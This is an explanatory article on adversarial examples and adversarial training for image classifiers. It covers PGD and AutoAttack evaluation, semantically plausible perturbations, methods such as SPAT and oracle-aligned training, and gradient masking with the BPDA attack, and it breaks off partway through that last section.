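# Adversarial training with semantically plausible perturbations, and gradient masking in defences

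## What are adversarial examples, and how does adversarial training work?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong, without changing its correct label. In the textbook case, an attacker shifts the colour values of a photograph's pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a network that had labelled it a cat now labels it a truck. Ordinary networks have no resistance to this. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network for comparison. That network correctly labels 94.78% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, but 0% once an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

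The 94.78% is the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right. The 0% is its robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Robust accuracy means little without a threat model, which specifies the alterations the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. An input's perturbation set is all the altered versions of it that the threat model allows.

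Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal version. A classifier $g$ computes a score $g_k$ for each class $k$ and picks the highest. Take an image $x$ that it correctly puts in class $c$. An image $z$ is then adversarial for $g$ at $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d,$$

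where $d(x,z)$ is a distance, $\varepsilon$ a limit on it, and the last condition keeps all $d$ pixel values in the valid range. The distance is nearly always a norm of the difference $z-x$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value in the picture move, each by at most that much. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. Nothing in the three conditions mentions the correct label of $z$. They take it for granted that a picture within $\varepsilon$ of a cat is still a cat, which is usually true at these sizes and says nothing about the many larger changes that also leave a cat a cat.

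Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the network's error rises or falls as each pixel changes slightly. A transfer attacker lacks the weights but knows roughly how the target was built and trained, so they train a substitute network, create adversarial examples against it, and try those examples on the target. A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

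### Training on the worst case

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues were already training networks on adversarial examples in 2014. The form that later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, the pair $(x,y)$ is an input and its correct label, and $\delta$ is the alteration, with one number per pixel value and a norm $\|\delta\|$ of at most $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on the altered input. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. The maximum is the loss under the most damaging alteration allowed. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of that worst loss over pairs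 from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (in practice, over the training set), and the minimum means that training seeks the weights that make this average as small as possible.

Adversarial training nests an inner maximisation, which attacks the current network, inside an outer minimisation, which trains it. In each round, the trainer replaces every image in a batch with an attacked version and takes an ordinary training step. That step changes the weights, so the old adversarial examples are out of date and the attack has to run again.

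The inner problem is the hard one, because a network's loss is an irregular function of its input, with many separate peaks. The cheapest attempt is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function discards everything but that direction, and each value moves the full distance $\varepsilon$. If the loss were a straight slope this would land exactly on the maximum. Since it is not, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of length $\alpha$ and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

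$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses what has become the normal recipe for CIFAR-10, ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Ten steps in one direction would change a pixel value by 20/255, so clipping is needed to keep the change within the limit. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, for every image in every round of training.

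### One step by hand

A classifier with two inputs illustrates the mechanism. Suppose its score is $s = 2x_1 - x_2$ and it answers "positive" when $s > 0$. The input $x = (0.5,\ 0.8)$, whose correct label is positive, scores 0.2, so the classifier labels it correctly. The cross-entropy loss for a positive label is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, which is 0.60 here. Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the ℓ∞ norm, so that $x_1$ can vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.7 and 0.9, and let $\alpha = 0.06$.

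The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-(2,-1)/(1+e^{s})$, or about $(-0.90,\ 0.45)$. Its signs are $(-1,\ +1)$, so a PGD step lowers the first input and raises the second. One step gives $(0.44,\ 0.86)$, which lies inside the allowed square, so the projection does not change it. The loss rises to 0.68, but the score is 0.02 and the answer is still "positive".

A second step leads to $(0.38,\ 0.92)$, outside the square, and the projection clips it to $(0.4,\ 0.9)$. The score there is −0.1, the loss is 0.74, and the classifier is wrong. FGSM would have reached this corner in one step, because the gradient of a linear classifier never changes direction.

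For the outer problem, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on $(0.4,\ 0.9)$, which is still labelled "positive". With a learning rate of 1, the weights change from $(2,\ -1)$ to about $(2.21,\ -0.53)$. The original input now scores 0.68 and the lowest-scoring corner of its square scores 0.41, so no alteration within the limit can change the answer.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

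If the evaluator in this example had stopped after one step, the attack would have failed, and the evaluator would have counted the input as robust even though there was an adversarial example 0.04 away in each coordinate.

For a linear classifier one can rule this out, since the worst corner follows from the signs of the weights. For a large neural network there is usually no such shortcut, and the evaluator depends on what the attack turns up. An attack that succeeds proves that an adversarial example exists, while an attack that fails proves nothing. If $A(x)$ is the altered input that an attack returns, a network that is right on the whole perturbation set of $x$ is certainly right on $A(x)$, but the converse does not hold. Averaged over the test set, this gives

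$$\text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack } A.$$

Weak attacks overstate a defence's robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower the measured accuracy towards its true value. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against their transfer and other black-box attacks and 46% against white-box ones. The network and the limit on alterations were the same throughout, so the difference came from the strength of the attacks.

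They had some reason to trust PGD, because when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Later tests showed that stronger attacks can find adversarial examples that plain PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that, on the same 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard large collection of photographs, one defended network scored 48.4% under 100 steps of PGD and another scored 46.0%. Under a stronger set of attacks, the first scored 42.4% and the second 43.1%, which reversed their ranking.

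Occasionally, a mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy that is close to the upper bound found by attacks. One small network on the RobustBench list is proven to resist every allowed alteration on 32.24% of the test images, and the attacks used to test it fail on 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 44.73%, about half that of the leading defences, none of which has a comparable proof.

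### AutoAttack and the present level

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, because published evaluations had become unreliable. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a network is very confident. AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune, and it counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

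Two of the four attacks are versions of an improved PGD, called APGD. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If not, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn and maximises a loss built from ratios of score differences, which stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary into another class. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

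Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence, not a conclusive one.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then turned the test into a leaderboard in *RobustBench*. To enter, a defence must generally have nonzero gradients, and must not use randomness or run an optimisation loop when it classifies, since defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. Alongside the AutoAttack score, the leaderboard gives a "best known" figure for cases where someone has found a stronger attack. A 2021 defence added a special block to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, against about 66.6% for the original network.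 Adversarial examples transferred from the original network cut the defence's score to 64.20%, which is below the original network's score. When transferred examples beat a direct attack, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the defended model's own gradients do not lead to the adversarial examples nearby. MeanSparse, an operation that flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features, raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operation reduced it to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%.

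Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard doesn't show the current level. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues beat the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model with a transformer, a type of network that had previously done poorly on small images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Huang and colleagues added a training signal from the internal features of an image-generating diffusion model. The figures below are for ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

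| Data | Source | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | RobustBench leader | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | ViT-B/2 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet | Croce and colleagues, top entry | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | Huang and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 76.30% | 56.42% |

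Larger models and datasets can achieve better results than the ImageNet rows show. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large transformer, trained on a web-scale image collection, that beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. The best leaderboard entries from 2023 score just under 60%, so this model would score about 71%.

The network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 list. Much of the improvement since then came from additional data. In results collected by Huang and colleagues, a mid-sized network reaches about 55% with the original training images alone, 63% with a million synthetic images added, and 67% with twenty million and much longer training. Robustness still reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel finds an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with undefended networks of the same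 or a closely related design.

### From the norm ball to a general set

All these figures concern one kind of perturbation set, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image. The formula does not need it to be a ball. Write $S(x)$ for whatever set of altered versions of $x$ one wants the network to withstand:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,\, x',\, y)\Big]$$

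With $S(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon\}$, this is the same problem as before. But $S(x)$ can also contain every rotation of an image up to 30 degrees, the same scene under different light, or, for a sentence, every version produced by swapping words for synonyms. These are semantically plausible perturbations, meaning changes that could occur in real data and don't change the correct label, however much they alter the pixels. Mądry and colleagues defined their set of allowed perturbations generally, chose the ℓ∞ ball for their experiments, and named "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity" as a direction for later research.

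Replacing norm-bounded perturbations with semantic ones such as rotations leaves the outer minimisation unchanged, but the standard tools for the inner maximisation no longer work. Clipping projects an image onto an ℓ∞ ball in one operation, but no such operation turns an arbitrary image into the nearest rotation of $x$, so the attack has to search over angles instead of pixels. AutoAttack does not apply either, because it was built for norm-bounded perturbations. The designers of such a defence must therefore also supply the search, usually for both training and evaluation. Any adversarial examples the search misses are then absent from both.

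## Why does a norm bound misjudge which changes keep the meaning?

A norm measures how much pixel values change, not whether the picture still shows the same thing. If the left half of a picture is black (value 0) and the right half is white (value 1), shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black. Hardly anyone would notice, but the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value, is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is also far above its usual limit. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 rows and three colour values per pixel, so 96 values change by 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, compared with a usual limit of 0.5.

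The ball can also include images whose meaning has changed. If ε is 0.5, every image's ball contains a uniformly mid-grey picture, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A network robust at this limit would have to classify that picture as both a cat and a truck. Nobody trains on photographs with a limit that large, but changes well below it can alter meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, cite one study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain (both are ImageNet classes) and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. They also replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise with the same ℓ2 norm as this change to the original photograph. The noise is invisible, but any ℓ2 limit that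 allows it also allows the pineapple.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls closeness in a pixel norm neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives an example of each failure: a slight rotation produces a large distance between images that look alike, while removing a few important edges changes how an image looks but produces only a small distance. Researchers still use pixel norms partly out of habit. Of the 32 papers surveyed in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), 27 used pixel norms, and half of those did so because other papers had. Convenience is another reason, since projecting onto a norm ball takes little computation.

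### What "plausible" can mean

Papers on perturbations beyond the norm ball tend to conflate three properties. A change is imperceptible if people can't tell the altered picture from the original, natural-looking if someone who saw only the altered picture would take it for an ordinary one, and label-preserving if people still give the picture its original label.

A noticeable change can leave an image that looks natural and keeps its label, and an image can have either of these properties without the other. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, attack classifiers by recolouring photographs with a colourisation network. An umbrella in a new colour looks natural and is still an umbrella, but anyone comparing the two pictures would spot the change. A cruder version of the attack turned the grey road under a car blue, and the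 classifier classified the picture as a tench, which is a fish. That picture keeps its true label but doesn't look natural. The same is true of the photographs in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which an attack had overlaid with geometric masks and which six people still classified with over 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 and got a passable 5, which looks natural enough but has lost its label.

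A semantically plausible perturbation has to look natural and preserve the label, but people may be able to notice it. Researchers often have to use evidence for one property as a substitute for evidence of another. A user study of whether pictures look real, such as the one Bhattad and colleagues ran, does not by itself show what people would call the object in them.

### Sensitivity and invariance

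A norm ball that is too small leaves some harmless changes out of training. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a ball that is too large does damage, because it trains the network to ignore changes that alter the true class.

Write $f(x)$ for the network's label and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the label people would give, with $\bot$ for images that people can't assign to any class. An ordinary adversarial example is sensitivity-based: the network's answer changes although the human label has not. An invariance-based adversarial example is the opposite case, an altered image $x^*$ within the limit for which

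$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot .$$

The picture has become something else, and the network has not changed its answer. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the smallest change that produces a different class has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

If some harmless alteration of $x$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, as a shifted edge usually is, every choice of ε has one of two problems. If ε is no larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the harmless alteration lies outside the ball, and the network may get it wrong. If ε is larger, the ball contains an image of another class, and training teaches the network to give that image the label of $x$.

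A better distance would help, but a perfect one is out of reach. A distance is aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example, so finding the distance is at least as hard as solving the classification problem. This does not rule out imperfect distances that improve on ℓ∞.

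Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision dataset on which networks had become strongly robust. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels were for the same new digit.

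With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%. The labellers all gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so they were not careless.

The networks did badly on the digits whose human label had changed. An undefended network gave the new label in 33% of cases at a limit of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network adversarially trained with PGD at 0.3 gave it in 0% and 16% of cases. The samples are small, with only 21 digits passing the 70% test at the lower limit, but every defended network in the comparison did worse than the undefended one at both limits.

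One network has been proved to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits at that limit, it gave the original test label 96% of the time and the human label 63% of the time (the paper's introduction has 60%). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people in 12% of cases, about what guessing would achieve. The proof is correct. MNIST digits are close to pure black and white, and a change of 0.4 leaves every black pixel at 0.4 or below and every white one at 0.6 or above. Thresholding at 0.5 would therefore recover the original digit exactly, but people looking at the same picture read the grey strokes.

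Choosing a smaller ball does not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that they agreed with people less as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 ignored real changes in meaning more often than an undefended network did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack improved agreement, though networks trained with large limits still did worse than the undefended network.

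It is less certain how far this carries over to photographs. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and a network can fit an excessive limit only if no two training images of different classes lie within that distance of each other. Crude features also become reliable in such a uniform dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is not very informative about handwriting in general but predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST. A more varied dataset would have fewer features of this kind.

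### When people also misread the attacked image

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) have since provided evidence from CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They built the model that ranked first on RobustBench for that dataset and collected the 2,629 test images it misclassified under AutoAttack. They asked three people and the language model GPT-4 to classify these attacked images and rate their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the unattacked originals.

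People's average accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted curves to the results of many training runs, and the curves predicted that networks' robust accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how much computing power was used to train them.

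An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and the network and most participants made the same mistake. The others showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

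The estimate is rough, partly because all three people belonged to the research team. The human total also implies that they correctly labelled only about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images, which puts their accuracy on the clean originals below 90%, so some of these pictures were hard to read even before the attack. And because only the network's failures could be removed, the correction could only raise its score. Still, the study contradicts the standard assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes what people see in a CIFAR-10 picture. Such changes explain only some of the network's failures, though, since 72% were on images that people could still read, and a gap of 17 points remains after the correction.

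Later work has added little human data. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images attacked within a bound of 8/255 and giving them a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had. This fits the earlier result, but the evidence is anecdotal because it comes from only two images and a restricted choice of classes.

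Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a reason to think that bad labels are the smaller part of the problem in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They repeatedly altered random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. The figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower figures, but even the most robust remained far above real photographs. Removing a few hundred ambiguous pictures from a benchmark doesn't stop networks from classifying as cats an enormous range of images that nobody would call cats.

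### Steering the attack away from other classes

If some images in the ball have changed their meaning, one remedy is to keep the ball but stop the training attack from producing them. Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) do this in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* by changing the loss in the inner maximisation. They accept ambiguous images in a test as long as the label still fits, but argue that training on them teaches the network the wrong thing.

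Ordinary PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, which erases features of that class and adds features of others. Their method, SPAT, maximises a label-smoothed version instead:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k^{LS}\log p_k(x'), \qquad y_k^{LS} = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{for the correct class}\\ \alpha/(K-1) & \text{for each other class}\end{cases}$$

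Here $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ out of $K$. With α = 0 this is ordinary PGD. With a larger α, the attack's objective also increases when the wrong classes become less likely, and Lee and colleagues reason that the attack will therefore concentrate on pixels that all classes share. The outer minimisation still trains on the correct label.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k - y_k^{LS}$, so the attack lowers the correct class's score only while the network's confidence in it is below $1-\alpha$. Above that, the attack raises the score and makes the image easier to classify. Undefended networks are usually very confident, so a larger α should weaken the attack on them. Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this account. One undefended network kept 25.3% accuracy under the modified attack with α at 0.00001, and 80.04% with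 α at 0.01. At α = 1 the attacked images were easier to classify than the clean ones, and training on them failed.

SPAT may therefore help because it preserves meaning, or simply because it weakens the training attack. The experiments don't separate the two. Sample images at 32/255 do look closer to the originals when α is larger, but the paper reports no human labels. Networks trained at limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and all tested at 8/255, did best with α at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. We would expect this pattern if larger balls contain more changes of meaning, but also if a network trained at twice the test limit benefits from a weaker attack.

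The main tests combined SPAT with two existing methods, TRADES and MART. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises the network when its predictions for clean and attacked versions differ. MART gives extra weight to images the network is unsure about. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CW∞ is a PGD attack whose loss compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

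| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | CW∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.97% | 57.32% | 54.38% |
| TRADES + SPAT | 84.60% | 58.22% | 54.97% |
| MART | 83.70% | 58.46% | 53.28% |
| MART + SPAT | 81.93% | 59.59% | 51.57% |

Lee and colleagues reported the 59.59% as a new best result, but the same network lost 1.71 points under CW∞. Every attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, so the lowest figure is the one to compare, and by that measure SPAT made MART less robust on CIFAR-10. With TRADES it gained 0.59 points but lost 1.37 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, MART with SPAT improved on every measure, by less than two points each time. The only other attack was single-step FGSM. Lee and colleagues ran neither AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year, nor any gradient-free attack, and they did not check for gradient masking. Without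 those tests, gains of about a point under PGD are too small to be reliable evidence of robustness.

### Oracle-aligned adversarial training

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, wanted robustness at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some attacked images keep their meaning and others look partly like another class. In their tests, doubling the limit in ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 cut a small network's clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute the drop to contradictory training goals, because the network must still classify an attacked frog as a frog when it looks partly like a deer.

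They call the human label the oracle and their method oracle-aligned adversarial training. The limit grows from 4/255 to 16/255 during training. Up to 12/255 they train as usual, assuming that attacks of that size don't change the label. Bartoldson and colleagues found changed labels at 8/255, but they attacked a far more robust network, and attacked images from such networks tend to look more like other classes. Beyond 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of step.

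In one, the inner maximisation subtracts a penalty for visible change:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y) - \lambda\cdot \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)$$

LPIPS is a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations, which *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already used to define a threat model. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the limit grows. The attack must now find errors that leave the picture looking much the same, and the network learns to give the attacked image the same prediction as the clean one. The usual LPIPS network didn't separate meaning-changing attacks from harmless ones, so Addepalli and colleagues computed the distance from a running average of the network they were training.

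In the other kind of step, the attack may change the meaning, and the training target changes with it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\tilde\delta)\;\big\|\;\alpha f_\theta(x) + (1-\alpha) f_\theta(x+\hat\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. $\hat\delta$ is an attack at a larger limit, 24/255, and $\tilde\delta$ is the same attack clipped to the current limit. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8. If the larger attack makes the network classify the frog as a deer, the target for the smaller attack at α = 0.8 is 80% frog and 20% deer. The method uses the network's prediction at 24/255 in place of a human judgement, on the grounds that attacks on a robust network tend to resemble the class they lead to.

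The strongest comparison is with AWP, a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. In these results, both methods use the same network design and no extra training data. RayS, like Square Attack, uses no gradients.

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square and RayS, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
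| CIFAR-10, oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 62.73% | 29.59% | 14.96% | 11.04% |
| CIFAR-100, oracle-aligned | 65.73% | 30.35% | 17.15% | 12.01% |

Addepalli and colleagues prefer to measure accuracy at 16/255 with gradient-free attacks, because gradient attacks on a robust network add features of other classes and gradient-free ones mostly do not. The preference is reasonable, but it favours the higher of the two accuracies, which differ by almost nine points for their method on CIFAR-10. Part of that gap must come from images that have changed class, and part from the gradient-free attacks' weaker search. Without human labels for the attacked images, nobody can say how much each contributes. Their best indirect evidence is that their method's advantage over AWP grows on high-contrast images, where a change of 16/255 is less likely to alter what people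 see.

They also trained a small network with and without the two filters. With both, it had 80.24% clean accuracy and withstood a strong gradient attack at 16/255 on 22.73% of images. With neither, clean accuracy fell to 77.16% and robust accuracy rose to 24.93%, compared with 19.66% for AWP. The improvement over AWP at 16/255 therefore comes from the rest of the recipe, such as the gradually rising limit. The filters recover clean accuracy and add about a percentage point of robustness at 8/255.

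Unlike Lee and colleagues, they checked for masking at length. Accuracy fell steadily to zero as they enlarged the perturbation limit, as it should if gradients lead to adversarial examples, and gradient attacks lowered accuracy more than gradient-free ones. They also ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and several attacks designed to get around misleading gradients, but AutoAttack still produced the lowest accuracy. Adding a further multi-target attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points. This is good evidence for the norm-bounded figures. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) presents a similar method that spares the salient parts of each training image. It relies on AutoAttack alone, arguing that AutoAttack's gradient-free component makes inflated results unlikely.

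All these filters remove images from the ball, and none adds the harmless ones that the norm excludes. Some robustness to those excluded images may come as a by-product. In a shorter version of their paper, Addepalli and colleagues report 70.5% accuracy against a recolouring attack that they had not trained on, compared with 58.8% for AWP. But shifting a black-and-white edge by one pixel moves the image a distance of 1, so no attack confined to 16/255 can produce that shift. SPAT's training does crop images at random, which shifts them by up to four pixels, but it never searches for the most harmful shift.

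## What is gradient masking, and how does it mislead an evaluation?

Gradient masking happens when a defended network's gradients stop leading attacks to adversarial examples that still exist within the perturbation limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows those gradients, then fails just as it would on a robust network, which has no adversarial examples within the limit. An evaluator who sees only that PGD failed records the same robust accuracy for both networks.

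### Where the term comes from

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. The classifier's output is constant over whole regions and changes abruptly at the borders between them, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. Yet adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of the classifier still fool the original.

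An attacker can get around gradient masking by training a substitute network on the target's answers to queries, then transferring adversarial examples from the substitute to the target. This attack was tested against defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one. On MNIST, distillation protected a network from FGSM when the attack used the network's own gradients, but the attack succeeded at every distillation setting tested when it used the substitute's gradients. The proposed explanation is that distillation shrinks the gradients around the training points, while the undistilled substitute still has usable ones.

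Papernot and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 0.15. At an attack limit of 0.3, FGSM on the network's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, and examples made using the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. Training at 0.3 instead cut both rates to below 1.5%. They concluded that robustness to tiny changes is a form of masking, whereas training on larger changes gives real protection. But they tested the second network only with FGSM, which is a weak test in light of later work on single-step training.

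Goodfellow, one of Papernot's co-authors, gave a fuller definition in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). A defence masks gradients if it works by making them useless to attack algorithms, for instance by making them too small, too noisy or point the wrong way. The defender need not intend this or know about it. CLEVER is a score that uses sampled gradients to estimate how large a change is needed to fool a network. Because it relies on gradients, as many attacks do, masking can make it overestimate that size.

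In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguished networks that learn during training to give misleading gradients from defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking of the second kind, and described three forms of it and an attack for each.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

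Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels, hoping to wipe out small perturbations. Rounding is a staircase function. Its gradient is zero on each flat stretch and undefined at each jump, so PGD usually computes zero and doesn't move. But the rounded image $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, and the attacker can act as if $g$ did nothing when computing gradients:

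$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker passes the current image $\hat{x}$ through the real defence, which rounds it. The attacker then computes the gradient of the classifier $f$ at the rounded image and uses that gradient to change $\hat{x}$. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

If the output of $g$ looks nothing like its input, the attacker needs a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, but only on the backward pass. Attacks that also used a stand-in on the forward pass were many times less effective against this defence and completely ineffective against another. Because its gradients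 are approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

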